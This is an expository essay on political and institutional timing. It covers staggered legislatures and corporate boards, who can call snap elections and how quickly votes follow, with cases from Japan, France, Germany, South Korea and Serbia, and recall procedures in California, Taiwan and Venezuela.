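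*Federalist* 63 also supports Wirls. Madison answered the fear that the Senate might become a tyranny by pointing out that "the periodical change of members" would renew the whole body unless the Senate first corrupted the state legislatures. He defended long terms as a source of stability and regular turnover as a protection against the senators.

Wirls's argument concerns what the framers intended and leaves open how staggering works in practice, where the older view is partly right. Madison feared that a brief passion would overcome all opposition, which could happen if the whole chamber were elected while the passion lasted. Under staggering, at least 66 senators always hold over from one Congress to the next. The democratic drawback is that the Senate that meets in January 2027 will combine the choices of voters in 2022, 2024 and 2026. Thompson objects that voting at different times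 may mix the wishes of several majorities, and that objection applies here with gaps of years instead of days.

### Staggered company boards

Companies offer some evidence of what happens to outsiders who must win two elections. Many American companies have divided their directors into three classes, with shareholders electing one class a year. This matters most in a hostile takeover, when a bidder tries to buy a company against its board's wishes. The board can usually stop the purchase with a "poison pill", which lets other shareholders buy new shares at a discount once the bidder's stake passes a set limit. Only the directors can cancel the pill, so the bidder has to replace most of them, which takes two annual elections.

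Bebchuk, Coates and Subramanian (2002), in *The Powerful Antitakeover Force of Staggered Boards*, studied the hostile bids made from 1996 to 2000. They called a staggered board "effective" if a bidder could not get round it, for example by adding seats to the board and filling them with allies. No bidder won control by election against an effective staggered board in that period. NBER's *The Powerful Anti-takeover Force of Staggered Boards* (2002), a summary of the study, reports that such a board raised a target's chance of staying independent from 34 per cent to 61 per cent. Bebchuk and his co-authors attributed this to the bidder having to wait at least a year, no matter when it appeared, and having to win two widely separated elections instead of a single vote on its offer.

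Bebchuk and colleagues also estimated that effective staggered boards reduced shareholders' returns by 8 to 10 per cent in companies facing hostile bids. They showed that most companies with staggered boards had adopted them before changes in takeover law made them so powerful, so, as with the Senate, the effect of staggering was not necessarily the reason for introducing it.

The study provoked a long argument. Gordon, in *Takeover defenses work. is that such a bad thing?*, mocked the idea that anyone should be shocked that takeover defences work, and questioned whether the findings justified rethinking the law. Researchers later examined more broadly whether staggered boards make companies less valuable. Cohen and Wang presented evidence that investors think they do. Amihud and Stoyanov objected in 2016 that the result lost its statistical significance under some specifications, and Cohen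 and Wang defended it in *Reexamining Staggered Boards and Shareholder Value* (2017).

Most of this dispute is about whether the delay harms shareholders, and it doesn't cast doubt on the delay itself. The rise from 34 to 61 per cent is harder to interpret because companies were not assigned their boards at random. Directors with a staggered board may also have been more determined to keep their companies independent, in which case the board explains only part of the difference.

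Corporate boards resemble legislatures most closely in the arithmetic of staggered elections. A bidder begins with no directors, as a new party begins with no senators, and both have to keep their support until a second vote. But waiting is much more expensive for a bidder, who has to keep a large sum of money available while the company looks for another buyer. A bidder also gains little from holding a third of the board, whereas a party with a third of the Senate can bargain over laws and use its seats to campaign. The failure of every bidder in the study therefore doesn't mean that new parties would fail as often, and it is very weak evidence about established parties, which start with holdover seats.

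### Japan, Argentina and Australia

Voters in Japan choose half of the 248 members of the upper house every three years. A new party that won all 124 seats would be one short of a majority and would normally have to wait three more years to gain one. This delay matters less than it would in the United States because Japan's lower house, which is not staggered, prevails if the two chambers disagree over who should be prime minister. A new party could therefore lead the government without a majority in the upper house.

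Argentina staggers elections to both chambers of its Congress. Voters elect half of the 257-seat lower house every two years, in alternating groups of 127 and 130, and a majority is 129. They also elect a third of the 72 senators each time, three from each of eight provinces. The leading party in a province wins two seats and the runner-up wins one. A new party that came first in every province would gain only 16 senators at each election. After two elections it would have 32, five short of a majority, so it would need a third. It would wait four to six years, plus the handover, for a Senate majority.

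In Australia, an ordinary Senate election fills 40 of the 76 seats, made up of half the state seats and all four territory seats. A party that won all 40 would have a narrow majority, but proportional representation makes that practically impossible, because a candidate needs only about 14.3 per cent of a state's vote to win one of the six seats being filled there.

Australia can also suspend the stagger. If the Senate rejects a bill from the lower house twice, at least three months apart, the prime minister can ask the governor-general for a double dissolution, which puts every seat in both chambers up for election. This helps newcomers because each state fills 12 Senate seats instead of six, so a candidate needs only about 7.7 per cent of the vote. But newcomers can't request a double dissolution, so they have to wait for a prime minister who has lost the same bill twice and is willing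 to risk an election over it. Australia has had seven double dissolutions since 1901, most recently in 2016.

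## Who can move an election forward or back, and how fast?

In a parliamentary democracy, an early election can cut a challenger's wait from years to weeks. How long a challenger waits therefore depends largely on who can dissolve parliament and whether they would gain by doing so.

### Who can dissolve parliament

In Denmark and Canada, the prime minister can bring about an early election alone. In France, the president decides and must consult the prime minister and the heads of both chambers, but can ignore their advice. Hungary's parliament can vote to dissolve itself. Germany's president can dissolve parliament only if the chancellor has lost a vote of confidence or parliament has failed to elect a chancellor with an absolute majority.

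Goplerud and Schleiter, in *An Index of Assembly Dissolution Powers*, turned rules like these into scores for 39 parliamentary democracies since 1945. Each person or body starts with 10 points, which stands for complete freedom to dissolve parliament, and every legal constraint multiplies that number by a fraction:

score = 10 × role × trigger × collective × barriers × conditionality

The role factor is 1 for someone who can put dissolution on the agenda directly. It is 0.5 for a parliament that can do so only through a normal event, such as a vote of no confidence, and 0.25 if it takes a crisis, such as repeated failure to form a government. The trigger factor applies to whoever takes the final decision and is 0.5 or less if somebody else has to start the process. The collective factor lowers the score of groups because their members have to agree. It is 0.85 for a cabinet, 0.7 for a simple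 majority in parliament and 0.4 for a two-thirds majority. The barriers factor falls by 0.1 for each year in which the constitution rules out a dissolution. The last factor halves the score for every other actor who must consent and reduces it by 5 per cent for every actor who only has a right to be heard.

A German chancellor can ask for a confidence vote at any time and so keeps the full 10 points for role. But the score is halved because parliament has to defeat the motion, and halved again because the president has to agree to a dissolution, which leaves 2.5. Germany's president scores 5, France's 9.03 and Denmark's prime minister 10. The weights are judgements, and small differences between countries mean little. The scores agree well with an older and coarser measure of presidents' powers, with a correlation of 0.81 across the 23 countries that appear in both.

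The index measures formal powers. Under Article 7 of *The Constitution of Japan* (1946, Japanese Law Translation), the emperor dissolves the lower house on the cabinet's advice, so the index gives the cabinet as a group 8.5 points. In practice the prime minister decides, according to *Dissolving the House of Representatives*, an explainer on Nippon.com. When a minister refused to sign the decision to dissolve the house in 2005, Prime Minister Junichiro Koizumi dismissed him and dissolved it the same day. The constitution also provides for a dissolution within ten days of a lost confidence vote, but that has happened only four times since the Second World War.

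Serbia is not in the index. Its president dissolves parliament on a proposal from the government, so under the index's rules the president would get about 5 points and the government about 4. Those scores would mean that neither can call an election alone. But until this autumn President Aleksandar Vučić's party also ran the government, so he could in effect choose the date himself. Goplerud and Schleiter suggest that researchers could add such party ties to the index.

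Bulmer notes that a broad power of dissolution tends to concentrate authority in whoever holds it, while a limited one strengthens parliament. This affects whom a challenger must persuade to get an early election. Where a prime minister decides alone, even a majority of legislators may be unable to get one unless they are willing to bring the government down.

### How soon the vote must follow

Once parliament has gone, the law leaves little room for delay.

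| Country | Minimum from dissolution to vote | Maximum | Where the limits come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 12 days | 40 days | Minimum in statute, maximum in the constitution |
| France (first round) | 20 days | 40 days | Constitution |
| Germany | None fixed | 60 days | Constitution |
| United Kingdom | 25 working days | 25 working days | Statute |
| Serbia | 45 days | 60 days | Minimum in statute, maximum in the constitution |

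Japan can reach its minimum only if the government gives formal notice of the election on the day of the dissolution, because election law requires at least 12 days' notice. German law sets deadlines for nominating candidates, but the interior ministry can shorten them for an early election. Britain's 25 working days usually come to 35 calendar days, or slightly more if there is a public holiday.

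The time between a dissolution and the vote is short, and candidates must register even sooner. When France's president dissolved the National Assembly on 9 June 2024, candidates had until the evening of 16 June to file their papers. British nominations close on the sixth working day after dissolution. Japanese candidates register on the day the official campaign opens, which in 2026 was four days after the dissolution. A movement that has no candidates ready when the election is announced will probably miss it.

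### Early elections since 2024

The table counts the days in four recent cases. The trigger is the event that legally opened the way to an early vote.

| Case | Trigger | Trigger to vote | Vote to new head of government | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan 2026 | Dissolution, 23 January | 16 | 10 | 26 |
| France 2024 | Dissolution, 9 June | 28 | 60 | 88 |
| Germany 2024–25 | Chancellor loses confidence vote, 16 December | 69 | 72 | 141 |
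| South Korea 2025 | Court removes president, 4 April | 60 | 1 | 61 |

Sanae Takaichi became Japan's prime minister in October 2025 without a general election. AsiaNews' *Sanae Takaichi's snap election sends Japan to the polls* (2026) reported that she announced on 19 January that she would dissolve the lower house four days later for an early election. It also reported that the 16 days between dissolution and vote were the fewest since the Second World War, compared with 24 in 2017, 17 in 2021 and 18 in 2024. Half the respondents in a newspaper poll opposed an early vote, and the opposition accused her of putting her own interests first.

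Takaichi still won easily. *Takaichi Dominates Japan's Lower House Election*, by Nakano and Szechenyi, reports that her Liberal Democratic Party won 316 of 465 seats, a gain of 118. The Centrist Reform Alliance, which two opposition parties had merged to form just before the election was announced, won only 49. Haste may have hurt it, although nearly seven in ten people in the same poll had already said that it was no serious challenger. The Diet, Japan's parliament, re-elected Takaichi as prime minister on 18 February, according to Jiji Press' *Takaichi Re-elected Japan's Prime Minister* (2026), and her second cabinet took office the same day, according to the Prime Minister's Office of Japan's *Inauguration of the Second Takaichi Cabinet* (2026).

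The early vote also pushed back the deadline for the next one. Lower-house members elected in October 2024 would have had to face voters by October 2028, but the new members can stay until February 2030. An opponent who was not ready in January 2026 may now wait 16 months longer than if Takaichi had not called the early vote.

Emmanuel Macron dissolved France's National Assembly on the evening his alliance lost the European Parliament elections, and the alliance lost about a third of its seats in the early election that followed. No bloc won a majority. An alliance of left-wing parties came first, but Macron chose Michel Barnier, a conservative whose party had finished well behind, as prime minister. He appointed Barnier 60 days after the second round, and Barnier took another 16 days to form a government, which parliament voted out on 4 December. France could not then hold another parliamentary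 election, because its constitution bars a new dissolution for a year after an early vote. The earliest possible date was about a year and three weeks after the second round.

German Chancellor Olaf Scholz dismissed his finance minister on 6 November 2024, which ended his coalition's majority. He first proposed a confidence vote for January, then brought it forward to 16 December under pressure from the opposition. He lost it on purpose, by 394 votes to 207. The president dissolved parliament on 27 December, the election took place on 23 February 2025, and Friedrich Merz became chancellor on 6 May. That was 181 days after the coalition broke up, even though one party had a clear lead and the likely chancellor was known from the start. Without the early election, Germans would have voted on 28 September 2025.

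South Korea's president serves a fixed five-year term, and nobody can call an early presidential election. If the office falls vacant, the constitution requires an election within 60 days. President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on 3 December 2024, and parliament impeached him eleven days later. The Constitutional Court removed him 111 days after that, and the government scheduled the election for the last day allowed. Lee Jae-myung won on 3 June 2025 and took office the next day, about 21 months before the regular election was due. He has a full five-year term, not the remainder of Yoon's.

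### Coalition talks

The last stage, forming a government, is the hardest to predict because it depends on how many parties have to agree. Britain changed its government the day after its July 2024 election because Labour had won a majority alone. Belgium held an election on 13 June 2010 and did not swear in a new government until 6 December 2011, 541 days later. Dutch-speaking and French-speaking parties disagreed about how to divide powers and money between the regions, and the constitution set no deadline for a deal. After its May 2019 election, Belgium took 494 days to form a full coalition government.

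Belgium's outgoing prime minister, Yves Leterme, stayed on as a caretaker during those months. His government passed a budget and joined the military intervention in Libya with parliament's approval. Long talks therefore leave the old government in place, with reduced authority.

Long coalition negotiations can also end with the largest party out of government. The New Flemish Alliance, a party only nine years old, won the most seats in Belgium's 2010 election and took part in months of negotiation, but the six parties that finally formed a government left it out. A new party that comes first without a majority may thus wait a year and a half and still not govern, and its rivals have some reason to prolong talks among themselves as long as they can.

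### Why leaders call early elections

A leader who can choose the date gives up the rest of a term that is certain for a new term that is not. Suppose a new term lasts L months, R months of the present one remain, and the prime minister wants to spend as long as possible in office. Let p be the chance of winning an election now and q the chance of winning at the end of the term. An early election gives an expected pL months in office, while waiting gives R + qL. The early election is better only if

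p − q > R/L

With two years left of a four-year term, R/L is 0.5, so the prime minister would have to believe that going early raised the chance of winning by more than 50 percentage points. With six months left, 12.5 points would be enough. A government far behind in the polls has little reason to go early. If its chance of winning today is 10 per cent, the gain from going early, p − q, cannot be more than 0.1, so an early vote makes sense only in the last five months of the term.

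When a government can choose the election date, a challenger who wins over voters early makes it less willing to call an election, because its chance of winning has fallen. A challenger who wants power quickly would do better to stay weak in the polls until the government has called an election, and then persuade voters within a few weeks.

The sum counts all months in office equally, but months with a two-thirds majority are worth much more to a prime minister who wants to pass laws. Takaichi's coalition had only a very thin majority in the lower house, which gave her a reason to call an early election even though it meant giving up about two-thirds of a term. By the sum alone, she should have waited unless she expected her chances to collapse.

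Leaders who choose when to hold an election seem to gain by it. In *The Electoral Benefits of Opportunistic Election Timing* (2016), Schleiter and Tavits studied 318 parliamentary elections held in 27 European countries between 1945 and June 2013. They used news reports, election studies and politicians' biographies to find out why each early election took place. They classed 44 elections as opportunistic because the government triggered them to exploit its own popularity or its opponents' weakness. Another 88 took place after a government failed, for example because a coalition partner left, and the other 186 took place on schedule.

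The prime minister's party won an average of 39 per cent of the vote in opportunistic elections and 31 per cent in regular ones. Three-quarters of prime ministers kept their jobs after opportunistic elections, compared with about half after regular ones. These differences exaggerate the benefit of timing, because a popular government is more likely both to call an early election and to win whenever it is held. Schleiter and Tavits therefore used the prime minister's constitutional power to dissolve parliament as an instrument, meaning a factor that affects whether a leader calls an early election but should not otherwise affect the result. Prime ministers with strong dissolution powers call more opportunistic elections, and few of them wrote the rules that grant those powers. With controls for the party's previous result and the economy, the estimated gain in vote share was about five percentage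 points.

The method assumes that dissolution powers affect the vote only through the timing of elections. But countries that let prime ministers choose the date freely, such as Britain, also tend to have large parties, which would raise the prime minister's vote whatever the date. Schleiter and Tavits checked for this and found that differences in party systems did not explain the result. However, their estimate was 11 points without the controls and only 2 to 2.25 points in Western Europe alone, so the size of the gain is much less certain than its direction. Goplerud and Schleiter studied 213 elections in richer democracies, including Canada and Australia, and found a similar gain of 4.1 to 5.8 points. It was largest when the economy was weak, and about 1.8 points smaller when the whole cabinet had to agree on the date.

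Leaders who call early elections gain a bonus on average, but not every leader benefits. The political scientist Alastair Smith argued that an unexpected early election may lead voters to suspect bad news ahead. In Canada, Jean Chrétien won the early election he called in 2000, but some voters resented it enough to vote against him. In Britain, Theresa May called an election in April 2017 with a lead of about 20 points in some polls and lost her majority in June.

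Of the 132 early elections in this study, two-thirds followed a government's failure, and confident governments called the rest. A newcomer's chance of an early vote therefore usually depends on a quarrel inside the government. Persuasion might help cause such a quarrel, since a junior coalition partner that is rising in the polls has a reason to leave, but a partner that is losing voters to the newcomer has a reason to stay and probably will.

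### Could Serbian voters force an election?

Serbia in 2025 and 2026 is a good test of whether voters who want an early election can get one against the government's will. In November 2024, a concrete canopy at the railway station in Novi Sad collapsed and killed 16 people. Students led protests against the corruption they blamed for the collapse, and in May 2025 they began to demand an early parliamentary election. The next regular election was not due until around the end of 2027.

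According to the Los Angeles Times' *Serbia's Vucic calls snap parliamentary election for October after months of protests*, demonstrations took place almost daily and sometimes drew hundreds of thousands of people. Vučić held out for 16 months, apparently waiting until he felt strong enough to run. On 9 September 2026 he dissolved parliament and set the vote for 25 October, 46 days later, one day more than the legal minimum.

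Vučić had his own reason to want an autumn election. The constitution barred him from a third term as president, and his second was due to end in the spring of 2027. He resigned on 27 September so that he could campaign to become prime minister. *Presidents, Assembly Dissolution and the Electoral Performance of Prime Ministers* points out that many European presidents have extensive powers over the timing of early elections. Vučić used his to time an election that he hoped would let him lead the next government.

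Vučić's list lost the election to the Student List, the movement's slate. Fakti's *Student List Wins 140 Seats in Serbia's Parliament* gives the final count, which included repeat votes at 53 polling stations on 1 November. The Student List won about 53 per cent of the ballots cast and 140 of the 250 seats, while Vučić's list won 39 per cent and 103 seats. Turnout was 69 per cent. Most of the new members were academics and teachers with hardly any political experience.

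The protests probably brought the vote forward. Vučić gave the country's tensions as his reason, and Serbians voted more than a year before they had to. But early elections are common in Serbia. It had held them in 2014, 2016, 2022 and 2023, and Vučić's party had come first every time, so he might have called this one without any protests. The students plainly could not choose the date. Even with hundreds of thousands of people in the streets, they waited nearly 18 months from their demand to the vote.

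Winning did not put the Student List in government at once either. Xinhua's *Serbia's new parliament formally constituted* (2026) reported that the new members took their oaths on 17 November, 23 days after the election, and then had 90 days to elect a government. Daily Sabah's *Serbia swears in new parliament after students-led ballot revolution* noted that the Student List had enough seats to govern without a coalition. When the first session ended on 25 November (CRTA, *Constitutive session concluded*, 2026), parliament had a speaker, six deputy speakers and 20 committees, but no new government.

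Hindustan Times' *Serbia's student-led movement may not form government until new year* quoted one of the movement's members of parliament saying it did not want to appoint a government hastily. The head of its parliamentary group expected one in the second half of December at the earliest, and the deadline is 15 February 2027. A government formed in that period would take office 98 to 159 days after dissolution, compared with 26 days in Japan. Japan's prime minister already had a party and a cabinet, while the Serbian movement had to find ministers after winning, with the budget due on 20 December and the country's main gas contract expiring on 31 December. An experienced opposition would probably have formed a government faster.

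Under Serbia's constitution, the speaker of parliament stands in for a president who resigns, so a member of the Student List became acting president in November, before the movement had a prime minister. Voters will elect Vučić's successor on 27 December, three months after he resigned.

Governments elsewhere have resigned much sooner. Bulgaria's cabinet did so on 11 December 2025, about two weeks after large protests against its budget began. The coalition relied on several parties, each of which had to decide whether staying in power was worth the political damage. Even after a resignation, Bulgaria's constitution requires three failed attempts to form another government before an early election can take place.

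### Changing the rules

A government that wants to move an election can try to change the law that sets its date. A simple majority can usually amend a date set by statute, but changing one set by a constitution normally takes a larger majority and sometimes a referendum.

Britain has the weakest protection, because it has no constitution above ordinary law. The Fixed-term Parliaments Act of 2011 took away the prime minister's power to dissolve parliament and scheduled elections every five years. It allowed an early election if two-thirds of all members of the House of Commons voted for one, or if the government lost a confidence vote and no government won one within 14 days. On Goplerud and Schleiter's scale, the prime minister's score fell from 10 to zero, and parliament received 4 points. David Cameron had agreed to the change to form a coalition with the Liberal Democrats, who did not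 want him to call an election as soon as the polls favoured his party.

The first test came in 2017, when Theresa May asked for an early election and got it by 522 votes to 13. Opposition parties would have found it hard to refuse without seeming afraid of the voters. In 2019 Boris Johnson asked three times between 4 September and 28 October, but never got more than 299 of the 434 votes he needed. On 29 October his government introduced a short bill, which needed only a simple majority, to set an election for 12 December regardless of the 2011 act. It passed the Commons that day by 438 votes to 20 and became law two days later.

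Those 438 votes would also have satisfied the two-thirds rule, because Labour had changed its mind. But Johnson did not need Labour's votes to pass an ordinary bill, and any later government with a majority could have used one too. The act held him up for 99 days, from his first attempt to polling day, while he had no majority. Parliament repealed it in March 2022 and returned the choice of date to the prime minister. The present parliament can last until July 2029, and the latest possible election date is 15 August that year.

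Schleiter and Tavits thought Britain was the only one of their 27 countries that could feasibly change its dissolution rules for partisan gain. In most of the others, such a change requires either an election first or a majority so large that several parties must support it. They may have been too confident that one party or alliance could not win such a majority alone. In Hungary, two-thirds of parliament could replace the constitution, and Viktor Orbán's alliance won that share in 2010 and wrote a new constitution the following year. It kept parliament's four-year term, though it had the votes to lengthen it.

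Some election timetables are set partly by ordinary law and partly by the constitution. In the United States, Congress set the November polling day by statute and could move it with another law, but the Twentieth Amendment would still end the old terms in January. Japan's parliament could change the 12-day minimum with an ordinary act, but the 40-day maximum is in the constitution, which has not been amended since it took effect in 1947.

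### Postponing an election

Emergencies are the usual reason for holding an election late. Many countries postponed votes during the first year of the Covid-19 pandemic, and the length of the delay depended partly on how much freedom the law gave those in charge. New Zealand's prime minister, Jacinda Ardern, could move the 2020 general election by four weeks, from 19 September to 17 October, on her own because the new date was still within the legal limit. In England, parliament passed a law postponing the May 2020 local elections for a year, so councillors served a year beyond their elected terms. Bolivia's presidential election moved from 3 May to 18 October, which kept an unelected interim president in office for another five and a half months.

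Poland's government tried to hold the 2020 presidential election on the planned date, 10 May. The constitution allowed a postponement only under a formal state of emergency, which the government did not want to declare. It planned a postal vote instead but could not organise it in time, and it opened no polling stations that day. The first round took place seven weeks late, on 28 June. The main opposition party used the delay to replace its candidate, who had fallen to a few per cent in the polls, with Rafał Trzaskowski, the mayor of Warsaw. He won 49 per cent in the second round. A postponement can therefore help a challenger who would have missed the original deadline, though the people who postpone elections seldom intend this.

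War can stop elections for much longer. Ukraine declared martial law when Russia invaded in February 2022, and a statute forbids national elections while it lasts. Parliament has to renew it, usually for 90 days at a time. Elections were due for parliament in October 2023 and for president in March 2024, but neither had taken place by the end of 2025. The constitution expressly extends parliament's powers until a new one meets after martial law ends, but provides only that the president serves until his successor takes office. Russia used this difference to claim that Volodymyr Zelensky was no longer the legitimate president after May 2024. Most Ukrainian parties rejected the claim, and in February 2025 parliament confirmed that he should remain in office until an election was possible.

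Under such rules, no one can work out in advance an upper limit on the minimum wait. Other democracies have similar provisions for war. Germany's constitution extends a parliament's term until six months after a state of defence ends. Canada's lets parliament sit beyond five years in a war or insurrection unless more than a third of its members object. Britain had no such clause and did not need one, because Parliament could extend its own term by statute. It did so every year from 1940 to 1944, and the general election of November 1935 was not followed by another until July 1945.

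## Can voters remove office-holders before their terms end?

Politicians usually hold the power to call an early election, but some laws let voters remove an elected official before the term ends through recall, a procedure voters can start themselves, usually with a petition. According to State of Elections, a blog on American election law, 19 states allow it.

Americans cannot recall the president, the vice president or a member of Congress. Maskell (2010), writing for the Congressional Research Service, noted that the drafters of the Constitution considered recall for members of Congress in 1787 and left it out. States can't add it on their own, according to the agency's *Recall of Legislators and the Removal of Members of Congress from Office*, because the federal Constitution sets the terms of federal officials. Recall therefore cannot shorten the wait for a new president or Congress.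 It does apply to state governors and legislators, many mayors, and, in a few countries, national legislators or even the president.

### From petition to successor

Many laws protect officials from recall for a time after they take office. The California Secretary of State's *Procedures for Recalling State and Local Officials* (2024) lists 90 days of protection for local officials, while the state's governor has none. Taiwan protects legislators for a year, and Venezuela protects its president for the first half of the term.

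To petition for a recall in California, organisers first file a notice giving their reasons, and the office-holder may reply. No court may judge the reasons insufficient. Once the state has approved the petition form, organisers have 160 days to collect signatures equal to 12 per cent of the votes last cast for the office if it is statewide, or 20 per cent if it is a seat in the legislature. Election officials then check the signatures against the register of voters.

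If enough signatures are valid, a vote follows. A simple majority decides it in California, but other places add a quorum. In Taiwan, the votes for removal must outnumber the votes against and also exceed a quarter of all eligible voters (Taipei Times, 2025). At 40 per cent turnout, a recall therefore needs 62.5 per cent of the vote, while above 50 per cent turnout a bare majority is enough.

Everyone who votes counts toward Colombia's quorum, so an official's supporters have a reason to stay at home. Suppose a recall is valid only if 50,000 people vote, and 45,000 want the mayor removed. If the mayor's 6,000 supporters also vote, turnout reaches 51,000 and the mayor loses, but if they stay at home, turnout is only 45,000 and the recall fails.

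The last stage is choosing a successor. Voters may do this on the same ballot or at a later election, or a deputy may take over. The method can matter more to a newcomer than any other part of the procedure.

### California in 2003 and 2021

Gray Davis, a Democrat, won a second term as governor of California in November 2002. Opponents who blamed him for a large budget deficit launched two recall campaigns on 5 February 2003, and the state approved a petition on 25 March. His opponents needed 897,158 valid signatures by 2 September.

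The drive went slowly until Darrell Issa, a Republican congressman, began paying people to collect signatures, the Los Angeles Times (2003) reported. CalMatters' *Are recalls rare?* puts Issa's donation at $2 million. His committee claimed to have collected about 70 per cent of the valid signatures, according to the ACE Project. If so, the other groups collected about 407,000 of the 1,356,408 valid signatures, less than half of what the law required. The petition might still have succeeded without Issa's money, because some people who signed for a paid collector might have signed for a volunteer later.

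The state certified the petition on 23 July, and the lieutenant governor set the vote for 7 October. Candidates to replace Davis had to file by 9 August. Northern Nevada Business Weekly's *Key dates in the California recall election* records that Arnold Schwarzenegger, a film actor who had never held elected office, announced his candidacy on 6 August. Candidates needed 65 signatures and a $3,500 fee to get on the ballot, and 135 qualified. Voters removed Davis by 55.4 per cent to 44.6. Schwarzenegger won 48.6 per cent of the replacement vote and took office on 17 November, 103 days after entering the race and about three years before the next regular handover.

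Schwarzenegger could win so quickly because other people had already spent six months campaigning for the recall. Issa had hoped to run but withdrew the day after Schwarzenegger entered. Schwarzenegger was also world-famous and had sponsored a successful ballot measure on after-school programmes, so he had less to do in two months than an unknown candidate would have had.

Six more weeks of collecting and checking signatures could have delayed the recall vote by almost five months. Under rules that the California Secretary of State published at the time, the lieutenant governor could have combined the recall with the primary of 2 March 2004 if the petition had been certified after 3 September.

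The 2021 attempt to recall another Democratic governor, Gavin Newsom, was much slower. Organisers served notice on 20 February 2020, and the state approved their petition on 10 June. The petition was one of six against Newsom, according to NSPR's *There are enough signatures to trigger a recall of Gov. Gavin Newsom* (2021). The organisers told a judge that the pandemic had kept them from collecting signatures at large events, and the judge extended their deadline by 120 days, from 17 November 2020 to 17 March 2021. Ballotpedia's *Newsom signature removal deadline passes* (2021) reports that they handed in 1,719,943 valid signatures, about 224,000 more than they needed.

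Voters then had until 8 June to withdraw their signatures, after which the state had to estimate the cost of the election and let a legislative committee review it. SCOCAblog's *Two state officials will shape the recall election* calculated that this review could last until 27 September, which would have put the vote in late November at the earliest. The legislature, which Newsom's party controlled, approved the money early and skipped the review. Newsom's allies presumably wanted a vote while he was ahead, much like prime ministers who call early elections. On 14 September, 62 per cent voted to keep him.

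| Stage | California 2003 | California 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting and checking signatures | 120 days | 386 days |
| Certification to vote | 76 days | 75 days |
| Vote to new governor | 41 days | Governor stayed |
| Total from approval of the petition | 237 days | 461 days |

The whole difference in the time to the vote came from the petition stage.

In November 2026, California voters approved separate elections to remove an official and to choose a replacement (Wolffe, 2026, *California voters overhaul recall elections, pass Democratic-backed Prop. 5*). This will make it much harder for a newcomer to repeat Schwarzenegger's success. The measure had about 52 per cent support with most votes counted, although a September poll had found 59 per cent of likely voters against it (cited in CBS News, 2026, *California Proposition 5 would change state recall elections. Here's what to know*).

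Under the new rules, the lieutenant governor replaces a recalled governor and serves out the term, unless the vacancy comes early enough for candidates to enter a coming statewide election and voters elect a successor then, according to Ballotpedia's *California voters will decide on amendment to eliminate successor election*. Had this rule applied in 2003, Cruz Bustamante, the Democratic lieutenant governor, who won only 31.5 per cent of the replacement vote, would have succeeded Davis. Schwarzenegger would have had to wait for another election.

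### Taiwan's recall votes of 2025

Taiwan's recall campaign tested whether voters could change control of a national legislature by recalling many members at once. The Kuomintang (KMT), the main opposition party, held 52 of the 113 seats and controlled the chamber with the help of a smaller party. President Lai Ching-te's Democratic Progressive Party (DPP) held 51. International IDEA (2025), an organisation that promotes democracy, reports that civil society groups started the recall petitions after the opposition passed measures that paralysed the Constitutional Court and cut the government's budget.

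Legislators had taken office on 1 February 2024, so the year of protection ended on 1 February 2025. Organisers then had to collect signatures from 1 per cent of a district's voters and, in a second round lasting up to 60 days, from 10 per cent. They collected enough signatures to force recall votes on 31 KMT legislators. The first 24 faced a vote on 26 July, 175 days after their protection ended, and the other seven on 23 August.

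All 31 kept their seats. Focus Taiwan (2025) reported that only seven of the 25 recalls in July (one of which was against the mayor of Hsinchu) won the support of a quarter of eligible voters. Those seven failed because more people voted against removal than for it. In August, no recall reached a quarter, and 64 to 69 per cent of voters opposed removal.

The quorum probably did not save most of the legislators. The Diplomat (2025) put turnout in July at 56.22 per cent. At that turnout, the votes of 44.5 per cent of those voting would have met the quorum, so winning a majority was harder. The recalls took place in districts that usually favour the KMT, and the DPP could not persuade enough KMT voters. The DPP sent a fifth of its central staff to Hualien, but the district's prominent KMT legislator, Fu Kun-chi, kept his seat.

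To gain a majority, the DPP needed to unseat at least six legislators and then win their seats at by-elections, which the law requires within three months of the announcement of the recall results, according to WYSU (2025). At best, it could have had a majority about nine months after the protection ended, more than two years before the regular election due in January 2028.

A new party would have a much harder task, because it would start with no seats and need 57. Voters cannot recall the 34 members elected from party lists, so the party would have to win 57 of the other 79 seats, or 72 per cent. It would need two victories to take each one. The DPP already held 51 seats, which gave it the same kind of advantage that holdover seats give an established party in a staggered election.

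### When officials control the procedure

Officials can also delay a recall, as they did when Venezuela's opposition tried to remove President Hugo Chávez. The constitution allowed a recall after the midpoint of his term, which Congressional Digest's *The Carter Center Referendum Report* (2004) dates to 19 August 2003. The next day, according to *2004* (2026), a history on the blog The Venezuela Reader, a civic group handed in 3.2 million signatures collected in February. The National Electoral Council rejected them because the group had collected them before the midpoint and without official oversight.

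The council then gave the opposition four days, from 28 November to 1 December, to collect signatures again. The opposition handed in about 3.4 million on 19 December, but the council did not begin checking them until 13 January, the Carter Center reported. On 8 June the council accepted 2,553,051 signatures, about 117,000 more than the law required. The vote took place on 15 August 2004, almost a year after the first attempt, and about 59 per cent voted to keep Chávez.

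The council had a plausible legal reason to reject the first petition, but its slow check of the second is harder to excuse. Caracas Chronicles' *2004* (2017), which is strongly critical of the government, accuses the council's pro-Chávez majority of obstructing the petition with strict rules introduced late. The delay nearly made the recall pointless, because four days after the vote Chávez entered the last two years of his term, when a recalled president's appointed vice president serves out the term without a new election. The delay also gave Chávez time to win back support with new social programmes, although no one can know how he would have done in 2003.

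British voters can sign a recall petition but cannot start one. Under the *Recall of MPs Act 2015*, a petition opens only after the Speaker of the House of Commons gives notice that a member of parliament has been sentenced to prison, convicted of making false expenses claims, or suspended from the Commons for at least 10 sitting days or 14 calendar days. If 10 per cent of constituents sign within six weeks, the member loses the seat but may stand in the by-election.

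The first petition, in 2018, concerned Ian Paisley, a Northern Irish member whom the Commons had suspended for 30 days over undeclared holidays and lobbying for Sri Lanka's government. Hansard Society's *First use of the Recall of MPs Act* reports that 9.4 per cent signed, so he kept his seat. A petition can open only if one of the three conditions applies, even if every voter in the constituency opposes the MP.

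### How often recalls succeed

Most recall attempts end before anyone votes. The California Secretary of State has counted 182 attempts against state officials since 1913. Of these, 57 targeted governors, but only two of those reached a vote and one succeeded.

| Officials and period | Attempts | Reached a vote | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| California state officials since 1913 | 182 | 11 | 6 |
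| Colombian local officials, 1994–2015 | 161 | 41 | 0 |

The Colombian figures come from *Recall election* (2019), which attributes every failure to low turnout. Colombia lowered both the signature requirement and the quorum in 2015.

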